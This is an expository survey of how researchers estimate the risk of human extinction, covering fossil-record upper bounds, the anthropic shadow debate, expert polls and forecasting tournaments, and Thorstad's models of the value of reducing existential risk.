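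The frequency of major disasters is further evidence about the risk. Asteroids at least 5 kilometres across strike about once every 6 million years, and the volcanic outpourings associated with mass extinctions occur once every 20 to 30 million years. Supereruptions that eject more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material may be much more common, at one every 17,000 years by one estimate. At that rate, humans would probably have died out long ago if every supereruption caused human extinction. The most severe eruption of the past two million years happened about 74,000 years ago, and communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

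A natural disaster could also be an existential catastrophe without killing everyone. The 200,000-year record can't be used to estimate that risk, because for nearly all of that time there was no civilisation to lose. Farming has existed somewhere for roughly 10,000 years. Applying the same 10% test to that shorter record gives a weaker upper limit on the risk of a natural event ending farming everywhere, about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2% a century.

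### The anthropic shadow

People can only observe a past in which humans survived. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that destroy observers. The same problem seems to affect estimates of extinction risk based on how long humans have survived. If it takes a species 200,000 years to develop the ability to date fossils, every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has survived for at least 200,000 years, however dangerous its world is.

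Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their ceilings. They added a step that humans must take before they can study their own past, such as acquiring language or science, and counted only the histories in which humans take that step before dying out. In the simplest version, the step is a single accident that is equally likely in any year. The correction is largest when the accident is extremely improbable, and $e^{-\mu t}$ then becomes

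$$(1+\mu t)\,e^{-\mu t}.$$

With this correction, the ceiling of 1 in 87,000 loosens to roughly 1 in 50,000, and 1 in 14,000 loosens to 1 in 12,000.

The effect is small because, in a very dangerous world, the few species that ever develop science must develop it early. If the extinction risk were 1 in 1,000 a year and the accident that leads to science took a million years on average, most of the species that developed science would have done so within a few thousand years. They would look back on a much shorter history than humans do.

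The correction can be much larger if science cannot develop early. In the most extreme model, science takes a fixed time to develop, and if that time is 200,000 years, human survival is no evidence about the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this model implausible. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 500 million chance of surviving for 200,000 years, and anyone willing to accept that much luck should not rule out that science could have developed early by luck. Archaeological evidence also counts against a fixed schedule. Symbolic art and other modern behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there is evidence of artwork and advanced tools in Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago.

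Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the record needs no correction, because what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence. The dispute centres on an example from Ćirković and colleagues, in which each period has a 50% chance of a supereruption and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Survivors in such a world would typically find eruptions in only 1 period out of 11, which understates the true rate by a factor of 5.5.

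An invented example shows why Thomas thinks this is misleading. Suppose people look back on eleven periods with one eruption, and the rate per period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. If they take their survival for granted, the single eruption favours the higher rate by about four to one. But they were about 280 times more likely to survive all eleven periods at the lower rate. Together, these two facts favour the lower rate by about 72 to 1, the same ratio as for a coin that landed heads once in eleven tosses.

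Thomas makes the same objection to the models of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, which take as given that humans developed science before dying out. That fact is itself evidence of a low extinction rate. When Thomas includes it, the probability of the evidence is $e^{-\mu t}$ multiplied by the chance that science develops within 200,000 years. The second factor is the same for every value of $\mu$, so the rates compare just as they did before any correction, even in the fixed-time model.

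The argument depends on whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. If a researcher chose ten young people at random and all of them lived to 100, that would be good evidence about their diet, but their age would show nothing if the researcher had gone looking for centenarians. Thomas thinks humans can reason like a Martian who was never in danger and learned the Earth's history from outside. Someone who thinks of humanity as a sample taken only from planets that survived will find the search for centenarians a closer comparison. The choice between these views makes little difference to the ceilings unless science had to develop on a nearly fixed schedule.

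### Why the record is little help after 1945

The ceilings apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or become smaller. Nuclear weapons were absent for more than 99.9% of the 200,000 years, so surviving those years is no evidence that humanity can survive nuclear weapons. The 10% test excludes only yearly risks above about 1 in 35 when applied to the 81 years from 1945 to 2026. Even at the Stern Review's 0.1% a year, humanity would have had a 92% chance of surviving this period.

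Some dangers are partly natural. Modern travel could spread a new disease much further than before, and a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that humanity's long record of survival still limits what one can claim about such dangers. Anyone who puts the annual extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied it by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the lowest upper bound on the natural risk is right.

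The upper limits on natural risk also help establish whether total risk has risen or fallen. Technology may have made natural disasters easier to survive, but it can't have removed more natural risk than there was. If natural risk was never above 1 in 87,000 a year, then total risk has risen if human-made risk is now higher than that.

It is harder to show that the human-made risk is that large. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues start from Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war in 1962 was at least one in three. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their most conservative ceiling. But one in a thousand is an assumption, and 1962 was an exceptional year. Averaged over the 81 years since 1945, that 1 in 3,000 comes to about 1 in 240,000 a year, which is below the 1 in 87,000 ceiling but above the 1 in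 870,000 ceiling.

Killing everyone is also much harder than causing a global disaster. The review *Extinction of the human species* points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone in every environment humans inhabit and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. It is therefore clearer that new weapons have raised the risk of mass death than that they have raised extinction risk by any particular amount.

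### Estimates before the tournament

In 1996, the philosopher John Leslie put the risk at 30% over five centuries, according to the encyclopedia article *Global catastrophic risk*. This is about 7% per century if the risk is spread evenly.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results of an informal questionnaire completed by participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction before 2100 was 19%. By cause, the medians were 5% for weapons based on molecular nanotechnology, 5% for superintelligent AI, 4% for all wars, 2% for an engineered pandemic, 1% for nuclear war and 0.05% for a natural pandemic.

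Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. People who attend a conference on catastrophic risk also probably worry about it more than most. Still, the respondents believed in a large rise. An extinction risk of 19% by 2100 averages about 1 in 440 a year, roughly two hundred times the upper limit of 1 in 87,000 for natural risk.

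Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* imply an even larger difference between human-made and natural risk. He put the total risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, including 10% from AI, about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war. He put the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, excluding disease, at 0.01%, or about one in a million a year, which makes the total about 1,700 times as high. The natural estimate is close to the upper limit he had helped derive a year earlier, but no comparable record supports the higher estimates. His estimates also cover all existential catastrophes, whereas the 2008 poll asked only about extinction.

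Ord expects the risk to fall. He gave humanity about even odds of avoiding every existential catastrophe and eventually fulfilling its potential. He put the chance of getting through the next 100 years at 5 in 6, which leaves at most a 40% risk for all the centuries afterwards. If the risk stayed at 1 in 6 per century, the cumulative risk over those later centuries would pass 40% in less than three centuries.

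### The forecasting tournament

Disagreements like these led researchers to try a more formal method. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They first made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

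Tournament organisers cannot wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that this slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for the subject. For the long-range questions, the Institute instead rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would say. This gives participants a reason to take the questions seriously, but they can do well by knowing the group's opinions even if the group is wrong.

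The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction (including a fall in the population to below 5,000) by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 20% and 9%. Few participants changed their minds, even though the Institute paid for successful persuasion.

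Rose Hadshar's account of the tournament also has forecasts for earlier dates. The median superforecaster put the total risk of extinction at 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. These figures cannot show directly whether the danger is rising, because a cumulative probability increases even at a constant hazard rate. If $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the chances of surviving to the beginning and end of a period of $n$ years, the average yearly rate within it is

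$$\frac{\ln(S_1/S_2)}{n}.$$

The medians then imply these yearly risks of extinction:

| Period | All causes, superforecasters | Natural causes except disease, superforecasters | Nuclear war, superforecasters | AI, superforecasters | AI, AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2030 | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 40,000 |
| 2031–2050 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 220,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 1,800 |
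| 2051–2100 | 1 in 7,100 | 1 in 1.7 million | 1 in 78,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 2,600 |

The natural risk hardly changes, as expected, and is below even the lowest upper limit derived from the fossil record. The total risk rises more than tenfold after 2030 and then stays about level. For the 2020s, the superforecasters thought extinction by nuclear war only two or three times as likely as extinction by a natural disaster. By their figures, most of the rise in risk that began in 1945 was still to come.

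The later changes are less reliable than they look in the table. The yearly risks from AI and nuclear war are each several times higher for 2051 to 2100 than before, but the total barely changes. The forecasts for separate causes add up to only about 0.47% by 2100, less than half of the total. Participants answered the question about total risk separately, and the median for each question may come from a different person. The AI experts' figures fall slightly after 2050, but this could easily be due to rounding and to which of the 29 experts gave the median answer.

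Bridget Williams summarises another question, which asked what year humans will go extinct. The median answer was the year 15,000 among superforecasters and 6261 among experts. If a superforecaster gives humanity a 99% chance of reaching 2100 and a 50% chance of reaching 15,000, the average risk between those years is about 1 in 19,000 a year, less than half the rate for the late 21st century. For the experts, the average risk falls from about 1 in 1,300 a year before 2100 to 1 in 6,600 a year between 2100 and 6261.

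The superforecasters' ranges imply that the annual risk of extinction keeps falling. Their median estimates gave a 5% chance that humans die out before 2250 and a 5% chance that they last beyond the year 1,640,000. Between the years 15,000 and 1,640,000, the average risk is about 1 in 700,000 a year. Forecasters who thought the annual risk was constant but didn't know what it was would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that they expected a time of perils. Williams reports that participants disagreed about that hypothesis. The question also covered only biological humans, so replacement by a different kind of descendant could count as extinction without being an existential catastrophe.

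### How far to trust the forecasts

Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. This would support the lower estimates if the same skill helps people predict the distant future, which nobody has shown. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

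The experts may not have been typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about existential risk is common in that movement. About half of the experts dropped out, according to a comment on the Institute's announcement, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in such risks.

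The wording of a question can also greatly change the answers when probabilities are small. In the Institute's survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by a factor of about a million. An employee of the Institute expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, since most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is reasonable, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

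Participants could not change their forecasts after 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions whose answers became known, out of 172 in the tournament. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that nothing would change, but the median of their forecasts was much more accurate than most individuals.

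Both groups underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025, AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-range questions and beliefs about risk by 2100, so the underestimate does not by itself show that people who gave higher estimates of existential risk were right. The participants also overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

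### When an estimate changes

An estimate of risk may change because the evidence has changed, not the hazard rate. In a 2004 estimate, for example, supereruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres occurred once every 1.1 million years. In a 2018 estimate, they occurred once every 17,000 years. The estimated frequency rose about 65-fold, although the volcanoes had not become more active.

Expectations about technology can change in the same way. In the 2008 Oxford poll, nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI tied for the highest median extinction risk. In Hadshar's table of the 2022 forecasts, AI has the highest extinction risk and nanotechnology doesn't appear. Nobody had built the feared nanotechnology weapons by 2022, so this probably reflects a change in what researchers worried about more than a fall in the danger.

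The fall from 19% in the 2008 poll to 6% or 1% in 2022 is not evidence that the world became safer, because the three medians come from different groups of people. Nearly all of these estimates put human-made risk far above natural risk, but the size of the gap varies. Ord's total is about 1,700 times his natural figure, while the median superforecaster's total by 2100 is about 230 times the natural figure. The fossil record supports a low estimate of natural risk, but estimates of human-made risk depend on judgement about weapons and technologies with little or no history.

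Some new evidence will change estimates of when a danger will arrive. Superforecasters who answered a survey after the tournament gave a median 0.225% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. The median rose to 1% when they assumed that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. A superforecaster who now thinks such AI is likely to arrive sooner should probably raise her estimate for this century, even if the danger itself has not changed since 2022.

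## What follows if risk stays constant: models and replies since 2020

An estimate of existential risk by 2100 does not cover how the hazard rate will change afterwards. The later rate affects the value of preventing a catastrophe, because the survivors might have a very long future or might die out a few centuries later. Many people who think the risk is high also think that reducing it is worth far more than other good causes. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argued that these two beliefs are hard to reconcile unless the risk soon falls.

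Thorstad calls the first belief **existential risk pessimism** and uses a 20% risk this century as his example. The second, the **astronomical value thesis**, is that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. He sets no threshold for "astronomical", but he treats a few times the value of the present century as much too small. In *High risk, low reward*, the version he wrote for *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, he accepts for the sake of argument that people should maximise expected value and that extra happy lives make the world better, and disputes only the calculation.

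### Why the level of risk cancels out

Thorstad uses a model that Ord devised and that Thomas Adamczewski explained at greater length in 2017. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, $v$, and the risk of catastrophe in each century is always $r$. Every catastrophe is an extinction, so nothing of value comes after it. The $i$th century adds $v$ only if humanity survives it and every century before it, which has probability $(1-r)^i$. The expected value of the world, $W$, is then

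$$V[W]=v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i=\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

If the risk is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only $4v$, the value of four centuries like this one. If the risk is 0.1% per century, it is worth $999v$.

Now suppose an action, $X$, cuts the risk in the present century by a fraction $f$, from $r$ to $(1-f)r$, and has no effect on later centuries. This adds $fr$ to the chance of surviving the century. If humanity does survive, it gains the value of this century, $v$, and a future worth $v(1-r)/r$, which together come to $v/r$. The value of the action is therefore

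$$V[X]=fr\times\frac{v}{r}=fv.$$

The risk $r$ cancels out, so halving a 20% risk is worth half a century, the same as halving a 2% risk. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut lowers the chance of catastrophe this century by more, but the people it saves can expect a shorter future, and these effects offset exactly. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only $v$.

With a population of ten billion, a century contains a trillion years of human life. In this model, a 1% cut in this century's risk is therefore worth ten billion life-years, which is still a great deal by ordinary standards. But some arguments for reducing existential risk rely on extremely small cuts, and a cut of one trillionth is worth a single life-year. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good than that.

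A constant risk has the same effect as a discount rate. *High risk, low reward* suggests that people who reject longtermism, roughly the view that the best thing anyone can do today is to benefit the far future, could rely on this. They would not have to claim that future welfare matters less in itself. A risk of 20% per century is equivalent to a discount rate of only about 0.22% a year, while economists often use rates of several per cent. Over a hundred centuries, though, it reduces a benefit to about one five-billionth of its value.

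### Cuts of a fixed size and cuts that last

Halving a 20% risk may be harder than halving a 2% risk, so it might seem fairer to compare cuts of the same absolute size. An action that lowers the risk from $r$ to $r-e$ has value $ev/r$, which is smaller when the risk is higher. A cut of a tenth of a percentage point is worth $0.005v$ when the risk is 20% and $0.5v$ when it is 0.2%. The value still cannot exceed $v$, because $e$ cannot be larger than $r$.

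Thorstad infers that people who dismiss existential risk as very low may be strengthening the case for reducing it. That is true only if a cut of a given number of percentage points is equally easy at any level of risk. Cutting a 0.2% risk by 0.1 percentage points means halving it, which could be much harder than cutting a 20% risk to 19.9%.

Some actions might also lower the risk in later centuries, for example by founding an institution that lasts. If an action cuts the risk by a fraction $f$ in every century from now on, its value is

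$$\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{v}{r}.$$

At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth about $0.56v$, and a permanent 90% cut is worth $45v$. Permanently removing all risk would have infinite value, but Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do it.

Muñoz Morán, in *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, extends the model to effects that last for different lengths of time. In the original model, persistence matters much more when the risk is low. If the risk is 20%, a 10% cut that lasts ten centuries is worth about $0.48v$, most of the value of a permanent cut, because humanity would probably not survive much longer anyway. If the risk is 0.1%, a ten-century cut is worth about $v$ and a permanent one about $111v$.

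### If later centuries are worth more

Future centuries might have more people, who might also live longer and better lives. Thorstad therefore considers futures in which the $i$th century is worth $iv$ (linear growth) or $i^2v$ (quadratic growth). Cutting this century's risk by a fraction $f$ is then worth $fv/r$ or $fv(2-r)/r^2$. An appendix to *High risk, low reward* adds cubic growth. The values of a 10% cut are:

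| Growth in value | Risk of 20% per century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Linear | 0.5v | 5v | 50v | 500v |
| Quadratic | 4.5v | 495v | 49,950v | 5 million v |
| Cubic | 60.5v | 73,505v | 75 million v | 75 billion v |

Growth makes the action more valuable at every level of risk, but far more so when the risk is low. At 20% risk, even quadratic growth gives less than five centuries' worth of value, because the civilisation will probably die out within a few centuries and so is unlikely to reach the enormous value of its hundredth century.

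Cubic growth could come from settling space in all directions at a constant speed, because the settled volume would grow with the cube of time. Thorstad warns that demographers expect the human population to shrink, and that the expansion would have to begin soon to make much difference.

Exponential growth in value can make the expected value of the future infinite even if risk stays constant. If value multiplies by a factor $a$ each century and the risk per century is $r$, this happens whenever $a(1-r)$ is at least 1. At 20% risk, this requires growth of 25% per century, or about 0.22% a year. Thorstad replies that exponential growth could not continue indefinitely. At 2.1% a year, average income would rise from 12,000 dollars to more than $10^{100}$ dollars within 110 centuries. He adds that people who are a million times richer are not a million times better off. Both points count against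 endless exponential growth, but value could still increase greatly over a few centuries and then stop growing.

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) quotes one estimate of the size of such an increase, from Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill. They estimate that the Earth could support ten billion lives per century, and the solar system a billion times that. Suppose the value of a century stays at $v$ for ten centuries, then jumps to a billion times $v$ and stays there. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth about 11 million $v$, even if the risk stays at 20% for ever. If the jump comes after 50 centuries, the cut is worth about $1{,}400v$, and if it comes after 100, only about $0.1v$.

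High constant risk is therefore compatible with the astronomical value thesis if humanity can expand enormously within a thousand years or so. Thorstad could reply that the number of people a region could support is a poor guide to how many will live there. It would also be surprising if a civilisation spread across the solar system faced exactly the same risk as one confined to the Earth. But in these examples, the timing of growth matters more than its mathematical form.

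### A short time of perils

Thorstad thinks pessimists can best defend the astronomical value thesis by adopting the time of perils hypothesis. In his model, the risk stays at $r$ for $N$ centuries and then falls to a post-peril level, $r_l$, for good. The future at the end of the dangerous period is worth

$$V_{\text{safe}}=\frac{v(1-r_l)}{r_l}.$$

An action that cuts the risk in the first century by a fraction $f$ is then worth

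$$V[X]=fv\left[1-(1-r)^N\right]+fr(1-r)^{N-1}V_{\text{safe}}.$$

The first term is the extra value gained during the dangerous centuries, which is always less than $v$. The second is the extra value gained afterwards. To realise it, humanity has to survive this century because of the action, which has probability $fr$, and then survive the other $N-1$ dangerous centuries. (The penultimate draft of *High risk, low reward* has $V[W]$ on the left of this formula, where the value of the action, $V[X]$, is meant.)

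Suppose the risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% from then on. A 10% cut this century adds two percentage points to the chance of surviving it. Humanity then has an 80% chance of surviving the second century and reaching a future worth $999v$. This part of the gain is $0.02\times0.8\times999v$, or about $16v$, and the first term adds only $0.04v$. For other cases, Thorstad gives these values:

| Post-peril risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
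|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The prose of the draft gives 160 centuries for the case just worked through, but the formula and the draft's own table give 16.

The dangerous period therefore has to be short, and the later risk has to be very low. Each extra dangerous century reduces the second term by a fifth. If there are 50 dangerous centuries, humanity has only about a 1 in 56,000 chance of surviving the 49 after this one, so a very safe future afterwards adds almost nothing. If the later risk is 1% per century, the action is worth less than two centuries even when the dangerous period lasts only two.

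Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and can expect a long life if she survives it. Her chance of surviving is 64%, so it makes sense to spend a lot on improving her odds. If the danger lasted for a year, she would almost certainly die whatever she did, and would do better to enjoy the time she had.

His general claim that pessimism lowers the value of reducing risk fails when the time of perils is short. If two dangerous centuries are followed by a 0.1% risk, a 10% cut is worth about $v$ when the initial risk is 1%, $16v$ when it is 20%, and $25v$ when it is 50%. The second term is largest at $r = 1/N$, so a proportional cut becomes more valuable as the initial risk rises to that level.

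Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall in this way. Pessimists think the risk is high because people have invented powerful technologies, and later technologies will probably be more powerful still. He considers arguments that growing wisdom, space settlement and the greater demand for safety in rich societies will reduce the risk, and finds them inconclusive. He leaves aside the idea that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, because it raises too many separate questions.

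### High risk now or in every century

Neither Ord's 1 in 6 nor the 19% median in the 2008 Oxford poll is an estimate for later centuries. When a reader raised this in an online discussion, Thorstad conceded that his definition of pessimism was "a bit misleading". In an early draft he had defined it as a view about this century alone, but then had to keep repeating that the models also assumed constant risk.

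The surprising results about high risk depend on the assumption that the risk will stay high. Someone can accept Ord's figure for the next hundred years without making that assumption, and Ord himself does not make it. His estimates imply that if humanity gets through those hundred years, it has about a 60% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from then on.

On Ord's figures, a 10% cut in the near-term risk adds about 1.7 percentage points to the chance of surviving the next hundred years, and one percentage point to the chance of avoiding every catastrophe. If avoiding every catastrophe means ten million centuries worth $v$ each, the cut is worth about $100{,}000v$. If the risk instead stayed at its initial level, the cut would be worth $0.1v$. The difference comes entirely from beliefs about the risk after the next hundred years.

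The assumption of constant risk also needs an argument, because being the easiest to calculate with doesn't make it the most likely. Thorstad said in the same discussion that few quantities stay moderate, rise sharply and then fall to almost nothing for ever, so the time of perils hypothesis would be improbable without evidence for it. Another reader replied that the hazard rate must have been low for most of human history, so a jump to 20% that lasts for ever would be strange too. The risk might also rise and fall repeatedly.

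### Uncertainty about the hazard rate

Nobody knows the hazard rate, and some critics think this uncertainty restores the case for reducing risk. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an online reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give humanity a very high or very low chance of surviving a billion years. It also cites Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggested that the Stern Review's rate of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If both rates are equally credible, the average rate used to value the future should be much closer to the lower one.

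Ord's model gives the same result for the value of the future. The Stern Review's rate makes the future worth about $9.5v$, and a rate ten times lower makes it worth about $99.5v$. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected value is about $54v$, the same as for a known risk of 1.8% per century.

The value of an action is different from the value of the future, however. A proportional cut in this century's risk is worth $fv$ at both the higher and the lower constant rate, so uncertainty about which rate is correct does not change its value.

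Uncertainty does make a difference to cuts of a fixed size. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the risk is 20% in every century and a 10% chance that it is 0.01%. A cut of size $e$ in this century's risk is then worth

$$ev\left(\frac{0.9}{0.2}+\frac{0.1}{0.0001}\right)\approx1{,}000\,ev.$$

Nearly all of this comes from the unlikely case in which the risk is low, because survivors would then have about 10,000 centuries ahead of them on average. But if the risk is only 0.01%, an action cannot cut it by more than 0.01 percentage points, so a cut of the same size in both cases is worth at most about $0.1v$.

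The action is worth $0.1v$, but multiplying two averages gives about $18v$, which is 180 times as much. The average risk this century is about 18%, so a 10% cut seems to add 1.8 percentage points to the chance of survival, and the average value of surviving is about $1{,}000v$. Multiplying these figures wrongly combines the large cut from the world in which risk stays high with the long future from the world in which risk was always low.

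A time of perils combines high risk now with a long future, so even a small chance that we live in one can matter a great deal. Suppose there are two dangerous centuries at 20% risk each, followed by a future worth ten million centuries. If this hypothesis is true, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth $160{,}000v$. At a credence of 1%, the hypothesis adds $1{,}600v$ to the expected value of the cut, but at one in a million it adds only $0.16v$.

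In the online discussion, Thorstad accepted that even a credence of about one in a million could be enough under many assumptions, particularly about how much value the future could hold. But he replied that the credence has to be in the right version of the hypothesis, because the future is worth much less if the risk falls but periodically returns to its present level. He also sees his argument as one of several that each reduce the estimated value of risk reduction by some factor and might together remove its advantage over other causes. How much his argument reduces that value depends on how likely a lasting fall in risk is, so applying the argument still requires an estimate of that probability.

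### Cumulative and background risk

Bostrom claims that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or $10^{-8}$, is worth a hundred million lives. He assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any time for a billion years. *Three mistakes*, published in revised form in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2024), uses this claim as its first example of faulty arithmetic.

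Thorstad objects that the calculation works only for a cut in cumulative risk over all ten million centuries. If the risk is constant, it can be no higher than about 1 in 540,000 per century for humanity to have even a $10^{-8}$ chance of lasting that long (Thorstad prints a slightly lower figure). Someone who thinks the risk is now 20% per century would have to expect it to fall by a factor of more than 100,000. A tiny cut in cumulative risk can therefore require an enormous cut in the risk per century.

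Thorstad adds that people alive today have little control over the risk in distant centuries. To keep it low, they would need their successors to make similar sacrifices, and they could not punish those who refused. One century at a 10% risk adds as much cumulative risk as 100,000 centuries at one in a million each.

Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives is much too high if the risk stays at 20% per century, but not if it falls. With constant 20% risk, cutting this century's risk by $10^{-8}$ would save an expected 50 lives in his scenario. If humanity instead has a 60% chance of lasting the full billion years after surviving this century, the same cut would save an expected 60 million lives, fairly close to Bostrom's figure, even if it didn't change the risk in any later century. Thorstad notes that the time of perils hypothesis is one way to preserve a high value for reducing risk,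 but mostly sets it aside in this paper.

*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a published reply, puts the chance of surviving a billion years at about 0.0045% if the risk is a constant 0.001% every thousand years. Defenders of Bostrom's calculation answer that humanity may have a reasonable chance of reaching a state where the risk is close to zero. Even a 10% chance of this, given survival this century, would make Bostrom's cut in risk worth ten million lives. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the risk falling to near zero and staying there.

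Thorstad's second complaint is that calculations about one danger often ignore all the others. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that Earth's population would otherwise stay at ten billion for a million years. Under one of their three risk estimates, each life-year saved would cost $18 to $50.

People saved from a pandemic could still die in some other catastrophe, along with all their potential descendants. Let $b$ be the biological risk per century and $r$ the total risk, including $b$. If the spending cuts biological risk by 1% in this century alone, the number of life-years it saves is

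$$10^{12}\times\frac{0.01\,b}{r}.$$

Thorstad also calculates the effect of a 1% cut that continues in every century. For the same estimate of biological risk, the costs in dollars per life-year are:

| Total risk per century | 1% cut in every century | 1% cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18–50 | 1,800–5,000 |
| 20% | 7,100–20,000 | 35,000–100,000 |

He compares these costs with about 100 dollars per life-year for the best global health charities, based on figures from the charity evaluator GiveWell. Three of the four entries are far above that. But governments often value a life-year at tens of thousands of dollars, so by their standards most of the spending would still be worth considering.

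The range of 18 to 50 dollars matches the original estimate only by coincidence. Millett and Snyder-Beattie multiplied a single century's cut in risk by 10,000 centuries of future life. If total risk is 1% per century, a permanent cut operates for about 100 centuries on average, and each catastrophe it prevents adds about 100 centuries of life, so the product is also 10,000.

The costs in the bottom row are so high because the benefit in the formula depends on $b/r$, the share of the total risk that is biological. That row combines a very low estimate of biological risk with a very high estimate of everything else, so the biological share is less than a thousandth. People who think the total risk is high usually think pandemics are a substantial part of it. Ord puts engineered pandemics at about 3% and the total at 1 in 6. With those figures, a 1% cut this century alone would cost about 140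 dollars per life-year, even if the total risk stayed constant. Background risk reduces the value of fighting a single danger, but by far less than the bottom row suggests if the estimates of biological and total risk come from the same person.

The third mistake Thorstad describes is assuming that the human population will grow as large as the available space allows. Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. Thorstad suggests that raising the birth rate could then do more good than preventing extinction.

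He also tests a much more optimistic model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, in which humanity begins to spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light after a thousand years. For the two projects Tarsney compares, reducing extinction risk does more good than ordinary charity as long as the later risk stays below about 1.34% per century. If settlers spend a thousand years building up each new planet before moving on to the next, the risk has to stay below about 0.145% per century. The models in this debate assume the level of risk in later centuries instead of explaining it.

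## Economic models in which risk rises and then falls, 2020 to 2025

Economists have built models to explain why the hazard rate might change. In several of them, existential risk rises while people are fairly poor and falls once they are rich enough to pay for safety, so the present could be a time of perils. The models differ on whether faster technological progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely, and much of the difference depends on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from introducing it.

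### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom distinguishes two kinds of risk. A **state risk** builds up as long as humanity stays in a given condition. Living with large nuclear arsenals is an example, because each year brings another chance of war. A **transition risk**, which Bostrom calls a step risk, comes from making a change and ends when the change is complete. He compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast does not halve the danger.

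Suppose humanity has to pass through ten dangerous levels of technology before it is safe, and the risk at each level is 1% a year. If it spends ten years at each level, it has about a 37% chance of surviving. If it spends five years at each, the chance is about 61%. Now suppose the danger comes from ten one-off experiments instead, each with a 10% chance of ending humanity. The chance of surviving all ten is about 35%, whether they take a century or a decade.

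If humanity stopped halfway and stayed at the fifth level forever, a catastrophe would eventually be certain, whereas if it stopped after the fifth experiment, it would have a 59% chance of having survived and would face no further danger.

One technology can pose both a transition risk and a state risk. People feared that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which was a transition risk, and the nuclear arsenals that countries built afterwards pose a state risk.

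### Aschenbrenner's model

Aschenbrenner circulated a draft of *Existential Risk and Growth* in 2019, and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute issued it as a working paper in 2020. His model produces an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which risk rises and then falls. The name comes from the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises when a country industrialises and falls when its people can afford to clean up.

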